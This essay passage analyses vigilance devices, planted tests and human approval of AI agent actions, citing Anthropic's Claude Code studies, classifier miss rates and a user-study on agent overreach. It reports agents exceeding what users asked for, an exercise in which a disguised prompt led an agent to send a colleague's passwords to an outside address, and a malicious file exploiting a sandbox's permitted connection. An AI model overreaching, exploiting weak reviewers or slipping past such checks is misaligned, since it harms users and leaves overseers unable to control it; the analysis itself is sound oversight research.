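Manufacturers argue that a driver who plays a game at 70 mph is misusing the car, since their manuals repeatedly tell drivers to stay attentive. NHTSA responds that misuse does not rule out a defect, particularly if the manufacturer could have foreseen it. This position is reasonable for a system whose safety depends on people doing a dull task for hours.

Tesla also argues that Autopilot makes driving safer overall. It told Consumer Reports that owners had driven billions of miles with it and that company data showed they were safer than drivers without assistance. This could be true even if some drivers stop paying attention, because Autopilot may prevent more crashes than their inattention causes. But people use such systems mainly on highways, which have the lowest rates of fatal crashes, so a fair comparison must use similar roads. Tesla's crash count is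 also incomplete. NHTSA found that the company mostly receives data on crashes that set off an airbag or a similar device, and airbags deploy in only about 18% of crashes reported to the police. NHTSA's own crash data can't show whether Autopilot is safer either, because the agency has no reliable mileage figures to compare the crashes with.

The best published evidence for reminders comes from the same study that showed drivers learning to exploit them. Lockouts fell from nine in the first week to one in the fourth, and the driver with the most lockouts became quicker to respond. Mueller and colleagues conclude that a lockout deters serious misuse, and suggest that earlier reminders and faster escalation might leave less time for distraction. Both ideas are plausible, but most of the lockouts involved one person, and the researchers have not tested the earlier, faster-escalating reminders.

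The immediate effect of an ordinary reminder was mostly on whether drivers held the wheel. Drivers had both hands off the wheel for 48% of the ten seconds before a stage 1 reminder and 35% of the ten seconds after it. The time they spent on activities unrelated to driving fell only from 26% to 23%, and they looked at the road slightly less afterwards.

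## What an acknowledgement proves

Drowsy train drivers can keep resetting a vigilance device, and wide-awake ones can cancel a warning without taking it in. An acknowledgement is still some evidence that the driver is awake and attentive, because people who are asleep or distracted sometimes fail to respond. The strength of that evidence depends on how often alert operators respond compared with drowsy ones.

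### The likelihood ratio

The likelihood ratio of a response measures how much likelier the response is from an alert operator than from a drowsy one:

likelihood ratio = chance of a response from an alert operator ÷ chance of a response from a drowsy operator

Multiplying the odds that the operator is alert by this ratio gives the new odds after a response. A ratio of 10 turns even odds into 10 to 1. If the ratio is 1, alert and drowsy operators respond equally often, and the odds don't change.

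The numbers in this example are invented. Alert operators respond to 99.9% of prompts, drowsy operators respond to 95%, and one operator in ten is drowsy. The table shows the expected results for 10,000 prompts.

| Operator | Prompts | Responses | Missed prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alert | 9,000 | 8,991 | 9 |
| Drowsy | 1,000 | 950 | 50 |
| Total | 10,000 | 9,941 | 59 |

Before a prompt, the chance that the operator is drowsy is 10%. After a response it is 950 out of 9,941, or 9.6%. It hardly changes because an alert operator is only about 1.05 times as likely to respond as a drowsy one. After a missed prompt it is 50 out of 59, or about 85%, because a drowsy operator is 50 times as likely to miss one. A missed prompt is therefore much stronger evidence of drowsiness than a response is of alertness.

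A missed prompt is weaker evidence of drowsiness if alert operators often miss prompts too, as busy German drivers did while shunting. If alert operators in the example missed 1% of prompts instead of 0.1%, a missed prompt would raise the chance of drowsiness to only 36%.

The ratio also depends on what one wants to know. A driver who has collapsed will almost never press a button on cue, so a press practically rules out collapse at that moment. But if drivers who have read a signal and drivers who haven't both cancel the AWS horn almost every time, a cancellation is almost no evidence that the driver has read the signal.

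A response is good evidence of alertness only if drowsy operators usually fail to give it. Suppose that alert operators pass a harder check 95% of the time and drowsy ones only 20%. A pass then lowers the chance that the operator is drowsy from 10% to 2.3%. The same reduction would take 31 ordinary acknowledgements if each provided independent evidence. But in 10,000 prompts, alert operators now fail 450 times instead of 9.

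### A hundred responses in a row

A vigilance device can collect as many as 90 acknowledgements an hour from an American freight driver at 60 mph. An unbroken record would be strong evidence of alertness if the responses were independent given the operator's state. That is, once we know whether an operator is alert or drowsy, their earlier responses don't help us predict whether they will respond to the next prompt.

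On that assumption, a drowsy operator in the example has only a 0.6% chance of responding 100 times in a row (0.95 to the 100th power), while an alert one has a 90% chance. After a perfect record, the estimated chance that the operator is drowsy would fall from 10% to 0.07%.

If habit makes drowsy operators respond as reliably as alert ones, each response has a likelihood ratio of 1, and an initial 10% chance of drowsiness stays at 10% however many times the operator responds. Brain recordings of people using Sifa showed them rousing briefly for each release, which suggests that some experienced drivers respond almost as reliably when drowsy as when alert.

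More likely, only some drowsy operators have the habit. Suppose half have it and respond 99.9% of the time, while the other half respond 95% of the time.

| Responses in a row | Chance of drowsiness if responses are independent | If half of drowsy operators have the habit | If all of them have it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9.6% | 9.8% | 10% |
| 10 | 6.3% | 8.2% | 10% |
| 100 | 0.07% | 5.3% | 10% |

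In the mixed case, 100 prompts are enough to identify nearly all of the drowsy operators without the habit. The drowsy operators who remain respond just like alert ones, so the chance that a responding operator is drowsy stays at about 5.3% however many more responses come in. An analyst who assumed independence would have estimated that chance at less than a seventieth of its actual value.

The calculation also assumes that the operator's state doesn't change. A hundred responses at 90 an hour take more than an hour, and a driver can go from alert to half asleep in that time. If only the last five responses come from the driver's present state, only those five are evidence about it. Even if they are independent, they reduce the estimated chance that the driver is drowsy to about 8% at best.

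### Tests with a known answer

The correct response to a vigilance prompt is always the same, so an operator can give it without looking at anything. In a planted test, the correct response depends on the content of the case, because a supervisor puts a known bad case among the real ones and records whether the reviewer rejects it. If every real case is good, a reviewer who approves everything unseen has the same perfect record as a careful one, but a single planted case is enough to distinguish them.

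A reviewer could also pass by rejecting everything, so the supervisor has to count good cases that were wrongly rejected too. For this reason, *Detection measures for visual inspection of X-ray images of passenger baggage* sorts a screener's decisions into four outcomes, by whether the bag contained a threat and whether the screener reported one.

Passing a few tests is only weak evidence that a reviewer rarely misses bad cases. A reviewer who misses 9.5% of bad cases still has a 5% chance of passing all of 30 independent tests, because 0.905^30 is about 0.05. The 95% upper bound on the miss rate after 30 passes is therefore about 10%. When there are no misses, dividing 3 by the number of tests approximates this bound well. One miss in the 30 would raise it to about 15%, and lowering it to 1% takes 299 tests without a miss.

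These tests also have to be independent. If a supervisor shows the same three pictures ten times each, and a reviewer who recognises a picture once always recognises it, the 30 passes provide only the same evidence as three, and the upper bound is about 63%.

Experiments disagree about how much missing a target once raises the chance of missing it again when people search images. Wolfe and Choi (2025), in *Error-prone states in visual search*, say that people looking for a letter T among Ls miss 5 to 10% of them, and that the misses are largely random, so missing a target once hardly affects the chance of missing it again in the same picture. But *Deterministic miss errors in visual search are due to the target* reports that, in some conditions, participants missed the same target twice in 12.8% of cases, when chance alone predicted 6.8%. Varying the tests is a sensible precaution.

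### False threats in airport baggage

Airports have used planted tests for years, through a system called threat image projection (TIP). *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?* (Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger, 2022) describes how it works. While a screener inspects passengers' bags, the software adds a stored X-ray image of a gun, knife or bomb to the image of a real bag. The screener then learns whether they caught it, and the system records the result. At many European airports, screeners who score below a minimum must stop screening until they have had more training and passed another test.

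Screeners at the airport in the study caught 88% of the projected threats. The share of real threats they catch is unknown, because real threats are rare and nobody records the ones that get through.

One objection is that screeners learn to recognise the tests, so a high score may show only that they are good at spotting fakes. When the researchers asked 51 screeners to judge 600 test images from their own airport, the screeners rated 34% as unrealistic. In some, the software had put the threat in an impossible place, such as through the heel of a shoe. Others showed a threat where no terrorist would leave it, such as a gun lying on top of a small purse.

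Even if screeners caught every unrealistic image, they must have caught about 82% of the others to reach 88% overall. Their miss rate on realistic tests would then be 18% instead of 12%, which is a serious difference but doesn't make the test worthless. The true difference is probably smaller, because screeners at work have only a few seconds, while those in the study had hours to examine the images after an hour's introduction to what might look wrong with them. But a real attacker may hide a bomb better than any image in the library does, and the study could not measure that.

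The problem was largely confined to images of loose items in a tray. When the software added a threat to one of these, screeners found the result unrealistic 65% of the time, compared with 8% for bags. Riz à Porta and colleagues suggest adding threats to bags more often but still adding some to trays, because screeners might otherwise pay less attention to trays. An airport can also prepare images of complete fake bags in advance and check that they look right, provided the screener can't see the real luggage and notice the mismatch.

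Covert testers avoid the problem of faulty images by carrying a real prohibited item through the checkpoint. *Aviation Security* (2016), a report by the US Congress's audit office, GAO, gives a figure of roughly 6,500 such tests a year in one national programme. That is an average of about 15 at each of nearly 440 airports, far too few to assess individual screeners. In 2015 the screening agency, the Transportation Security Administration, concluded that earlier results from the programme were unreliable and the pass rates probably too high. It has since hired a contractor to run independent tests for comparison.

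GAO found gaps in the American TIP records as well. Nearly 14% of airports submitted no results in fiscal year 2013. TSA had also switched the tests off for long periods on some new X-ray machines because of incompatible software. It also revises its image library, removing threats that almost every screener spots and reviewing those that screeners often miss. This keeps the tests useful, but a change in the average score may come from changes to the library rather than in how well screeners detect threats.

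### Why rare targets get missed

Reviewers who hardly ever see a bad case become worse at finding one. WBUR (2011) describes an example from Jeremy Wolfe's laboratory experiments in which 20 bags contain weapons. A typical participant misses about four of them in a pile of 40 bags, but eight or nine when the same 20 are in a pile of 1,000.

Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner (2005) reported the original finding in *Rare targets are often missed in visual search*. Participants searching cluttered images for tools missed 7% of the tools when half of the images contained one, and 30% when only 1% did. In real cancer screening and airport baggage checks, well below 1% of cases contain a target, according to *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026).

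This is partly because people give up sooner when they expect to find nothing, and become more reluctant to report a target. Cox (2026), in *The low-prevalence effect vs. prevalence induced concept change*, notes that false alarms usually fall along with correct detections when targets are rare. The bias can reverse when targets are common. Schneier, in *The Limits of Visual Inspection*, quotes an experiment in which false alarms rose when 98% of simulated bags contained a target.

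Another reason is closer to what happens in a train cab. Fleck and Mitroff (2007), in *Rare Targets Are Rarely Missed in Correctable Search*, asked 20 young adults to look for a tool among photographs of toys, fruit, clothes and birds. They pressed one key if they found a tool and a different key if they didn't. Half of them could also press a third key to correct their previous answer.

| Share of images with a tool | Missed, without a correction key | Missed, with a correction key |
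|---|---|---|
| 50% | 10% | 4% |
| 10% | 19% | 10% |
| 2% | 31% | 10% |

Without corrections, the second group would have missed 27% of the rarest tools. So in many cases they saw the tool, but only after pressing the key for "absent", which was the right answer for almost every other image. A driver who automatically cancels an AWS horn and notices the red signal a few seconds later has done much the same thing.

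Hasty presses are unlikely to be the whole explanation. According to *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance*, Wolfe and others later tried seven remedies, including making people respond more slowly and having two people search together. Slowing people down didn't help, as it should have if haste were the only problem. The one remedy that worked was to insert bursts of images in which targets were common and tell participants how they had done, but it also led them to raise more false alarms.

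Experts also miss more targets when targets are rare. Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe mixed 50 mammograms showing cancer and 50 without it into a hospital's normal workload, according to HealthManagement.org's *Even expert mammographers can miss breast cancer cases*. The readers missed 30% of the cancers, but only 12% when they read the same cases as a separate set, in which half showed cancer. The researchers did not choose the cases to measure the hospital's overall miss rate, as Scientific American's *Why We Don't See Lions, Bombs and Breast Cancers* notes, so the comparison is more informative than either figure. It suggests that a test with many positive cases can greatly overstate how well someone does in ordinary work.

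In *Prevalence effects in newly trained airport checkpoint screeners*, Wolfe, Brunelli and colleagues (2013) found that airport screeners miss rare targets too. But not every study has found the effect. *Visual Search of Experts in Medical Image Reading* found no increase in misses for rare lesions, even among novices, possibly because the task was fairly easy. Fleck and Mitroff also cite a large 2003 radiology study in which rarity made no significant difference to accuracy.

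### Do tests make the job too easy?

Another objection is that planted cases make bad cases more common. If people search better when targets are common, a reviewer's test score measures performance on a job that the tests have made easier.

This criticism is fair for a separate examination but weaker when the tests run throughout the real work, because the reviewer then inspects real cases in the same frame of mind and any improvement applies to them too. Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues (2026) tested whether detection of real targets improves in *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials*. Students looked for a T or an O among similar letters. In one block, the researchers scattered 50 planted targets among 150 ordinary displays and measured detection only on the ordinary ones. In one experiment, the students found 74.4% of the real targets in that block and 68.7% in a block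 without planted targets. False alarms stayed below 2%, unlike in the earlier experiment with bursts of targets.

The benefit was limited to the kind of target the researchers planted. When every planted target was a T, students got better at finding Ts but not Os, and vice versa. Eye tracking helps to explain this, because students looked earlier at items that resembled the usual planted target but didn't look at more items before giving up. Telling them the answer after each planted target raised their scores somewhat but wasn't necessary for the benefit.

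An airport that mostly plants guns may therefore do little to help its screeners find an unusual bomb. Data from a baggage-screening game are consistent with this. The Association for Psychological Science's *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed* reports that players found 92% of the illegal items that appeared more than 1% of the time, but only 27% of those that appeared less than 0.15% of the time. Players also had less chance to learn what the rarest items looked like, which may explain part of the gap.

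It is also unclear how much a realistic number of tests would help. The 50 planted targets raised the share of displays with a target from 20% to 40%, and no airport could put a fake weapon in one of every four bags. Becker and colleagues cite research in which detection improved more at airports that adopted TIP than at those that hadn't, but the performance data on TIP are secret, so outsiders can't examine how test frequency affects detection. In breast screening, *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* found that planted cases did not improve detection beyond what two independent readers achieved, though this is a demanding comparison because a second reader doubles the work.

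A supervisor who wants to know how reviewers perform when bad cases are rare has to keep the tests rare too, so results come in slowly. If one case in 1,000 is a test, a reviewer has to review about 30,000 cases to complete 30 tests. Pooling results from many reviewers gives an accurate average much sooner, but it can hide the worst performers. In a team of 30 who share the work equally, one person who approves everything without looking raises the team's miss rate by only about three percentage points.

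## Human approval of actions by AI systems

An AI agent is a program that uses a language model to carry out a task through a series of actions, such as editing files, running commands or sending messages. It may misread an instruction and delete the wrong files, or follow a malicious instruction hidden in a web page. People therefore supervise agents and other automated systems, mostly in one of these ways.

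| Scheme | What the person sees | How often | If the person does nothing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approving each action | the command or change the agent proposes, with buttons to allow or refuse it | up to hundreds of times a day | the agent waits |
| Watching an agent work | a running account of its actions, with a way to interrupt | continuously, in principle | the agent carries on |
| Signing off decisions | a case and the result the system recommends | once per case | usually the case waits, though a procedure may let the decision take effect after a deadline |

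Claude Code, a programming agent from the AI company Anthropic, at first asked users to approve actions one at a time. By default it could read files but needed permission to change them or run most commands, according to Anthropic's *Beyond permission prompts* (2025). Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code* points out that a developer could not start a long task and walk away, because the agent would soon stop and wait for an answer. Anthropic's *Trustworthy agents in practice* describes a later option in which the agent presents its whole plan and the user approves it once, before work starts.

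Watching an AI agent work is the form of oversight least like a dead man's switch, because the agent keeps going if the watcher falls asleep. A designer could make the agent pause unless someone pressed a key every ten minutes, but the keypress would only show that someone was there.

Human sign-off is common for decisions about people, such as when a caseworker confirms a benefit decision or an officer confirms a face match. A programmer who reviews an AI agent's finished code does a similar job. In each case, the reviewer sees the result but may see little of how the system reached it.

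### What security warnings do to attention

Researchers have studied computer security warnings for much longer than they have studied AI agents. Like an approval prompt, a warning interrupts someone who is busy with something else and calls for a decision. In *How Polymorphic Warnings Reduce Habituation in the Brain*, Anderson, Kirwan and colleagues scanned the brains of 25 people while showing them repeated warnings. Activity in the regions that process vision dropped sharply at the second showing and kept falling. In a second experiment, 80 people saw warnings on their own computers while the researchers tracked their mouse movements as a rough measure of attention. In both experiments, people habituated less to warnings whose appearance kept changing.

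A single session can't show whether attention to warnings recovers overnight, so Vance, Kirwan and colleagues followed people over several days in *What Do We Really Know about How Habituation to Warnings Occurs*. Vance, Jenkins and colleagues give a fuller account in *Tuning Out Security Warnings*. They scanned participants' brains and tracked their eyes over a five-day working week. Attention partly recovered between days but still declined over the week.

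The same researchers then ran a three-week field experiment in which people saw privacy warnings as they installed mobile apps. These warnings are closer to an agent's prompts, because the user is deciding what a piece of software may do. People heeded the warnings less over time, but the decline was much slower when the warnings varied. According to BYU Marriott School of Business' *Paying Attention to Notifications* (2018), people heeded varied warnings "20 percent more of the time".

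The researchers had picked the best four of twelve variations: a warning symbol, a red background, a jiggle and a zoom. To explain the effect, they suppose that the brain stores a model of a warning and responds less to anything that matches it, so a changed warning gets more attention. This weaker response to a familiar warning is habituation in the psychologist's sense, and changing the warning's appearance is a reasonable remedy for it. But a user who pays full attention to the warning still has to understand the command it contains.

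Some of the older experiments that Vance and colleagues review are more direct. In one from 2013, users clicked through the same dialog many times in quick succession, and only 14% noticed at once when its contents changed. In a follow-up, showing the dialog more often cut the share who noticed to about a third. Another team found that people ignored risky warnings less often when the answer buttons moved to random positions, much as an alerter with two buttons makes a driver look at the light.

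People may also tune out a warning they have never seen before. *The Fog of Warnings* (2025) reports three experiments, two in the field and one with brain imaging, in which habituation to everyday notifications carried over to new security warnings that resembled them. Making the warnings look different or require a different kind of response reduced this carryover. An agent's request to list a folder and its request to delete one often appear in the same box with the same buttons. If the finding applies to agents' requests, which nobody has yet shown, a few hundred harmless prompts could weaken a developer's response to the first dangerous one.

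### What a 97% approval rate means

Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reports that users accepted 93% of Claude Code's permission prompts. The company's more recent *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) puts the figure at 97%, which Anthropic takes as a sign that many users approve prompts by reflex.

The approval rate alone can't show whether users read the prompts. If 97 of every 100 requests are sound, a perfect reviewer approves 97% of them, while someone who never reads a prompt approves 100%. Anthropic says that most prompts are probably for safe, routine commands. It also says that users reject 39% of the plans the agent shows them, so they are evidently willing to say no. That is suggestive, but a plan contains many choices that a user might want to change, and rejecting a plan is often a way of asking for a better version.

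Many users also switch the prompts off. Anthropic found that 25% of interactive sessions start in a mode that bypasses permission checks, and that 62% of users have used this mode or clicked "don't ask again" for shell commands. Sydney's train drivers wedged their pedals with flag sticks for a similar reason. But the software openly offers the option, and a developer working on a disposable copy risks little by using it.

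*Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 incident reports and found that user review had contributed to 105 of them. In 80 of these the user had turned on automatic approval, and in 31 the prompt was uninformative (some reports had both problems). One prompt was a request to run "python3 setup.py". The command looks routine, but it runs whatever code the file contains, and the prompt showed none of it. Incident reports leave out sessions in which nothing went wrong, so they can't show how risky either problem is.

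A developer can give an approval prompt full attention and still lack the facts to answer it. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (2026) argues that the information needed to judge an action may lie outside the action. Sending a file to a colleague may be harmless unless the agent copied customer records into the file ten steps earlier.

### A dangerous command among the routine ones

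To find out what reviewers miss, Anthropic hired 1,053 testers through a research vendor to work with Claude Code in a test environment. The testers knew they were being evaluated but not for what. Partway through each session, one permission prompt showed a clearly dangerous command in place of the real one. Approving it did no damage because only the displayed text had changed.

143 testers, or 13.6%, refused it. Anthropic's classifier, a model that judges each action before the agent carries it out, blocked 89% of the same commands. Every figure in the table can be calculated from the totals Anthropic published.

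| | Classifier blocked it | Classifier allowed it | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tester refused it | 137 | 6 | 143 |
| Tester approved it | 800 | 110 | 910 |
| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

Adding the testers to the classifier would have raised the share of commands caught from 89.0% to 89.6%. If the testers' mistakes had been unrelated to the classifier's, they would have refused about 16 of the 116 commands that the classifier allowed, but they refused only 6. These commands were probably harder for people to spot too. A second check that fails on the same cases as the first adds less than one would expect from its own detection rate.

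The testers also refused about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session but only about 5% after 50 or more prompts. Habituation or fatigue could explain the drop equally well. However, each tester saw only one planted command, so the figures compare different people, and those who had already reached 50 prompts may have been clicking through them quickly from the start.

Anthropic published these results to support a change to its own product, and the testers had nothing of their own at risk. A developer whose company's database is at stake may well read more carefully. But 86% of the testers approved a clearly dangerous command, so the low stakes would have to have had a large effect to explain the result.

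Anthropic also looked at real sessions from May and June 2026. Among those its safety systems had flagged, 6.3% of the manually approved sessions contained a serious harmful action that the user had not explicitly asked for, compared with 2.4% of those under the classifier. This comparison is weaker because users chose their own mode, a model graded the harm, and the flagged sessions may not resemble the rest.

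### An independent experiment

*Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026) reports a preregistered experiment with 113 people from outside the software industry. Each supervised a simulated assistant through a day of 18 actions, including emails, a trip to the airport and purchases. The assigned tasks required 11 of the actions, and the other 7 went beyond what the user had asked for.

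One group approved or refused every action. In the second group, a model had already approved 8 actions that it classified as safe, and people decided the rest. In the third, people set their own rules beforehand by choosing "allow", "ask" or "never" for spending money, sending information, deleting things and reading private data.

| Group | People | Prompts per person | Overreaching actions approved when shown | Overreaching actions blocked overall |
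|---|---|---|---|---|
| Approve every action | 34 | 18 | 40% | 60% |
| A model filters first | 44 | 10 | 46% | 54% |
| Own rules | 35 | 10.9 | 67% | 40% |

The people who saw every action approved 94% of the required actions and 40% of the overreaching ones, a ratio of about 2.3, so they were not simply clicking "allow". They distinguished between the two far better than the Anthropic testers did. But they made only 18 decisions, too few to form a habit, and spent an average of about eight seconds on each.

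Calling all seven actions overreach is also a bit harsh. One was phoning the airport to confirm the flight, which 88% of this group approved and many travellers would welcome. Without that call, the approval rate for overreach falls to 32%. The other six included reading private messages, buying a lounge pass and permanently deleting an old timesheet. Some people may have wanted those too, since they judged whether an action seemed useful, while Yan scored whether anyone had asked for it.

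Surprisingly, the third group, who wrote their own rules, blocked 20 percentage points less overreach than those who approved each action (95% confidence interval 8 to 32). They chose "ask" 114 times out of 140, so their rules rarely decided whether an action went ahead, and when asked, they said yes more often. Perhaps having set a rule made them feel already protected, though the experiment can't show why. They felt no less in control than the others. Yan added participants to this group after the random assignment had ended, so the comparison is not fully randomised.

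The second group tested a popular remedy, which is to cut out routine prompts. Each member saw 10 prompts, 7 of them for overreaching actions, compared with 7 of 18 in the first group. People who search for rare targets usually do better when the targets become more common, but this group did not, and there was no sign that removing the routine prompts made its members more careful with the rest. A longer experiment might give a different result, because 18 prompts in one sitting are unlikely to tire anybody.

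### From approving to interrupting

Users change how they supervise as they gain experience. In Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), people with fewer than 50 Claude Code sessions let the agent run without any approvals in about 20% of sessions, and those with around 750 sessions did so in over 40%. They also interrupted more, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for people with around 10 sessions. (A turn is one stretch of work by the agent between messages from the user.)

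Anthropic interprets this as a shift from approving each step to monitoring and intervening when necessary. That may be right, but the interruptions are weaker evidence of safety monitoring than they appear to be. The most common reason, accounting for 32% of them, was to supply missing technical information or a correction. Another 17% occurred because the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much. Users who approve every action can also steer the agent by refusing approval, so some of the extra interruptions may replace refusals. Experienced users probably also set harder tasks, which could lead to more interruptions.

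The median turn lasts about 45 seconds, short enough for anyone to watch. By January 2026, one turn in a thousand lasted more than 45 minutes. Someone supervising one of these longer turns must watch a long, mostly uneventful stretch of competent work and notice when it goes wrong, much as the supervisor of a self-driving train must.

Three months later, Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products* gave a more doubtful account of interrupting agents, saying it works only if users are technical and attentive enough to notice the agent going off course. Noticing this gets harder as agents write more complicated commands or work in groups. *From Delegation to Action Approval* (2026) offers an untested hypothesis, based on a study of developers, that watching an agent may make approval worse because people who expect to interrupt it read its requests less closely.

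### Where the comparison with trains breaks down

A vigilance device checks for a sign of life, which a driver gives even by pressing it without thinking. An approval prompt is meant to obtain a judgement, and a developer who clicks "allow" without reading shows only that someone is at the keyboard, which was already fairly clear. AWS is therefore a closer comparison than Sifa, because cancelling its horn is supposed to mean that the driver has taken in the signal.

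Stopping is also less reliably safe for an agent than for a train. A halted train can cause trouble, as the stationary train near Bedford showed, but signals normally protect it. An agent that stops halfway through moving a customer database may leave half the records in each place, and one that stops after shutting down a website for an update may leave it down. When Claude Code runs with nobody to ask and the classifier has blocked three actions in a row, or twenty in all, the program ends. This is sensible if the agent is trying to do something harmful, but the program may end partway through a change. To make stopping safe, someone has to design the task so that every step either finishes or leaves things as they were.

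Approval can fail even when the reviewer is alert. An American freight driver at 60 mph gets at most 90 alerter prompts an hour, and each takes a moment to answer. *Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026) gives the hypothetical example of a reviewer who gets 500 requests from an agent in a day. At eight seconds each, the average for Yan's participants, these would take a little over an hour. At a minute each, which is not long for a complicated command, they would take more than eight hours and leave no time for other work. A developer running several agents therefore has to skim the requests.

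Finally, an agent, unlike a signal, can argue for approval. It may claim, sincerely or because an attacker controls it, that a deletion is harmless or that the user has already agreed to it. Anthropic's classifier receives only the user's messages and the actions themselves, so that the agent can't talk it into a bad decision. A human reviewer normally reads the agent's explanation first, and often has little other information.

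### Article 14 of the EU AI Act

The European Union's AI Act requires human oversight of high-risk AI systems, which include many used in hiring, credit scoring, policing and border control. Under Article 14, developers must design these systems so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. The overseer must be able to understand what the system can and can't do, interpret its output, disregard or reverse that output, and stop the system with a button or similar procedure that brings it to a halt "in a safe state". On paper, the safe-state requirement addresses the risk of stopping a system partway through a task.

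Article 14 also requires that the design enable overseers to remain aware of automation bias, the possible tendency to rely automatically, or too much, on what the system produces. This is a modest requirement, because a train driver can know about automatic cancelling, as most of the British drivers in the AWS survey did, and still cancel warnings automatically. The article does not require a person to approve every action, and it sets no minimum share of errors that an overseer has to catch.

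The EU's AI Act is stricter about remote biometric identification, such as matching faces in a crowd against a list of suspects. An organisation may not act on a match until at least two people with the necessary competence, training and authority have separately verified it. In policing, migration, border control and asylum, where such systems matter most, the EU or a member state can waive this rule by law if it considers the rule disproportionate.

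A second reviewer helps if the two make different mistakes. Suppose each wrongly confirms 20% of the system's false matches. Both will confirm only 4% if their errors are independent, but still 20% if the same lookalikes fool both of them. The reviewers need to decide separately, because a second reviewer who can see that the first has said yes is likely to agree. Even reviewers who never meet may make the same mistakes, since they look at the same two photographs, which the system chose because they look alike.

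These duties were due to apply from 2 August 2026, but an amending law that came into force on 27 July 2026 postponed them. They now apply from 2 December 2027 for systems that are high-risk because of their use, and from 2 August 2028 for AI in products that other EU safety laws already cover, such as medical devices. Evidence about how overseers behave under Article 14 is therefore some years away. The article does not cover most coding agents unless somebody uses them for one of the high-risk purposes.

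### Does sign-off mainly move the blame?

When a person approves an action, the supplier gains a record that the customer agreed to it, and the customer's managers gain a named employee who made the decision. The employee may have had only eight seconds to decide, and the prompt may not have shown what the command would do. After the Thompsontown collision, Conrail insisted that its dead crew must have disabled the safety system, although it had no evidence for this. An approval log would make it much easier to blame the operator, because it is evidence that somebody pressed the button.

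The people giving approvals may not object to a scheme that works poorly. Yan's participants felt equally in control under every scheme, including the one that blocked the least overreach. An organisation with a log full of approvals and staff who feel in control has little reason to find out how many bad actions get through.

But the classifier can't fully replace the person, because only the user knows what they meant and somebody has to ask them. When Anthropic tested an early version on 52 real cases in which its agent had gone beyond what an employee wanted, the classifier missed 17%. In most of the misses that the company examined, the classifier had identified the danger but wrongly treated the user as having consented to it. For example, a user who says "clean up the PR" (a proposed set of code changes) has not necessarily agreed to let the agent overwrite the project's history.

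Anthropic partly accepts this. It describes the classifier as arguably a step backwards for anyone who carefully reviews every action, and still recommends that people check high-stakes changes to live systems themselves. It also argues that laws should not require approval of every action, because this would "create friction without necessarily producing safety benefits". Anthropic has an interest in that conclusion because it sells agents that are worth more when they run unattended, but the conclusion is consistent with the tester study and with most of what happened in train cabs.

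Responsibility can also make reviewers careful, provided they have enough time, can see the consequences of an action and can refuse it without a manager complaining about the delay. It is fair to blame a reviewer for a bad approval under these conditions, but when none of them hold, the reviewer's role is mostly to take the blame if something goes wrong.

### Fewer prompts and firmer limits

The argument for asking less often is that reviewers' attention runs out. *Oversight Has a Capacity* models a reviewer who tires a little with each request. In the model, beyond a certain point, sending more actions for review lets more dangerous ones through, so the safest rate is below reviewing everything. The risk scores for the actions are real, but the reviewer's behavior is assumed, so the model shows how this could happen but not where that point lies for real reviewers.

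Anthropic has cut its prompts in two ways. In October 2025 it introduced a sandbox, which uses the computer's operating system to restrict which files the agent can change and which websites it can reach. The agent works within those limits without asking. In the company's internal use, the sandbox reduced prompts by 84%, but Anthropic has not reported whether people read the remaining prompts more carefully. It then added the classifier and made it the default for new Claude Code sessions on its Pro, Max and Team plans from 14 August 2026. In late October it announced the same change for most of its other apps.

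A sandbox, like automatic train protection, works regardless of what anyone has acknowledged. In February 2026, as a security exercise, an Anthropic researcher tricked a colleague into giving Claude Code instructions that looked routine. One step told the agent to read the colleague's passwords for a cloud service and send them to an outside address. The agent did so in 24 of 25 attempts. Careful approval might have caught this, but the colleague believed the task was genuine. A classifier that checks whether the user asked for an action would have found that the user had. Limits on which files the agent could read or which network addresses it could reach would have blocked the theft regardless.

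Limits on an AI agent can work as built and still fail if they leave a gap. Anthropic's Cowork, an agent for office work, runs code inside a virtual machine that can access only the folder the user has selected, partly because the company doesn't expect office workers to judge shell commands. The machine could also connect to Anthropic's servers, which the product needs to function. An outside researcher showed that a malicious file could make the agent use that permitted connection to upload the user's documents to an attacker's account. Anthropic has since closed this route.

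Developers can rely somewhat less on approvals and limits when mistakes are reversible. *From Delegation to Action Approval* recommends checkpoints that let developers undo an agent's actions, with approval kept for the risky ones. Anthropic estimated that 0.8% of the actions it sampled from its customers' agents were irreversible, such as sending an email to a customer. At that rate, a reviewer with 500 requests a day would be left with about four. The number worth reviewing is surely higher, because a model made the estimate from limited context and an agent can do serious harm with an action that is technically reversible. But even if it were a few dozen a day, a person could read them properly.

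Users' clicks are also a poor guide to how often a product should ask for approval. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of software practitioners, cautions that repeated approval may reflect fatigue rather than preference. If a product stops asking about a command because the user has allowed it ten times, a tired user may have given it standing permission without meaning to.

### Measuring what reviewers catch

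A company could run a test like Anthropic's on its own staff by planting commands during real work, as airports do with false threats. The software would have to block each planted command even if the person approved it.

Testing this way takes a long time. At 100 prompts a day, with one in 1,000 a test, a developer would need 300 working days to complete 30 tests. More frequent tests give quicker answers, but developers may start to assume that any alarming command is a test. They would still have to refuse it, so this matters less than it might seem, unless they also start refusing good commands.

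An automatic reviewer is much easier to test than a human one, because it can judge a thousand commands in one run without fatigue. But its results depend heavily on what the testers give it.

| Test of Anthropic's classifier | Dangerous actions missed |
|---|---|
| 52 real cases of an agent exceeding its instructions | 17% |
| 1,053 planted commands from the tester study | 11% |
| Attacks designed by Apollo Research, a safety company, after Anthropic had strengthened the classifier | 7% |
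| 1,000 artificial attempts to leak data | 5.7% |

The tests used different versions of the classifier, so the order may partly reflect improvements to it. The real cases are the most relevant but also the fewest, and with only 52 of them, the true miss rate could plausibly be between about 9% and 30%.

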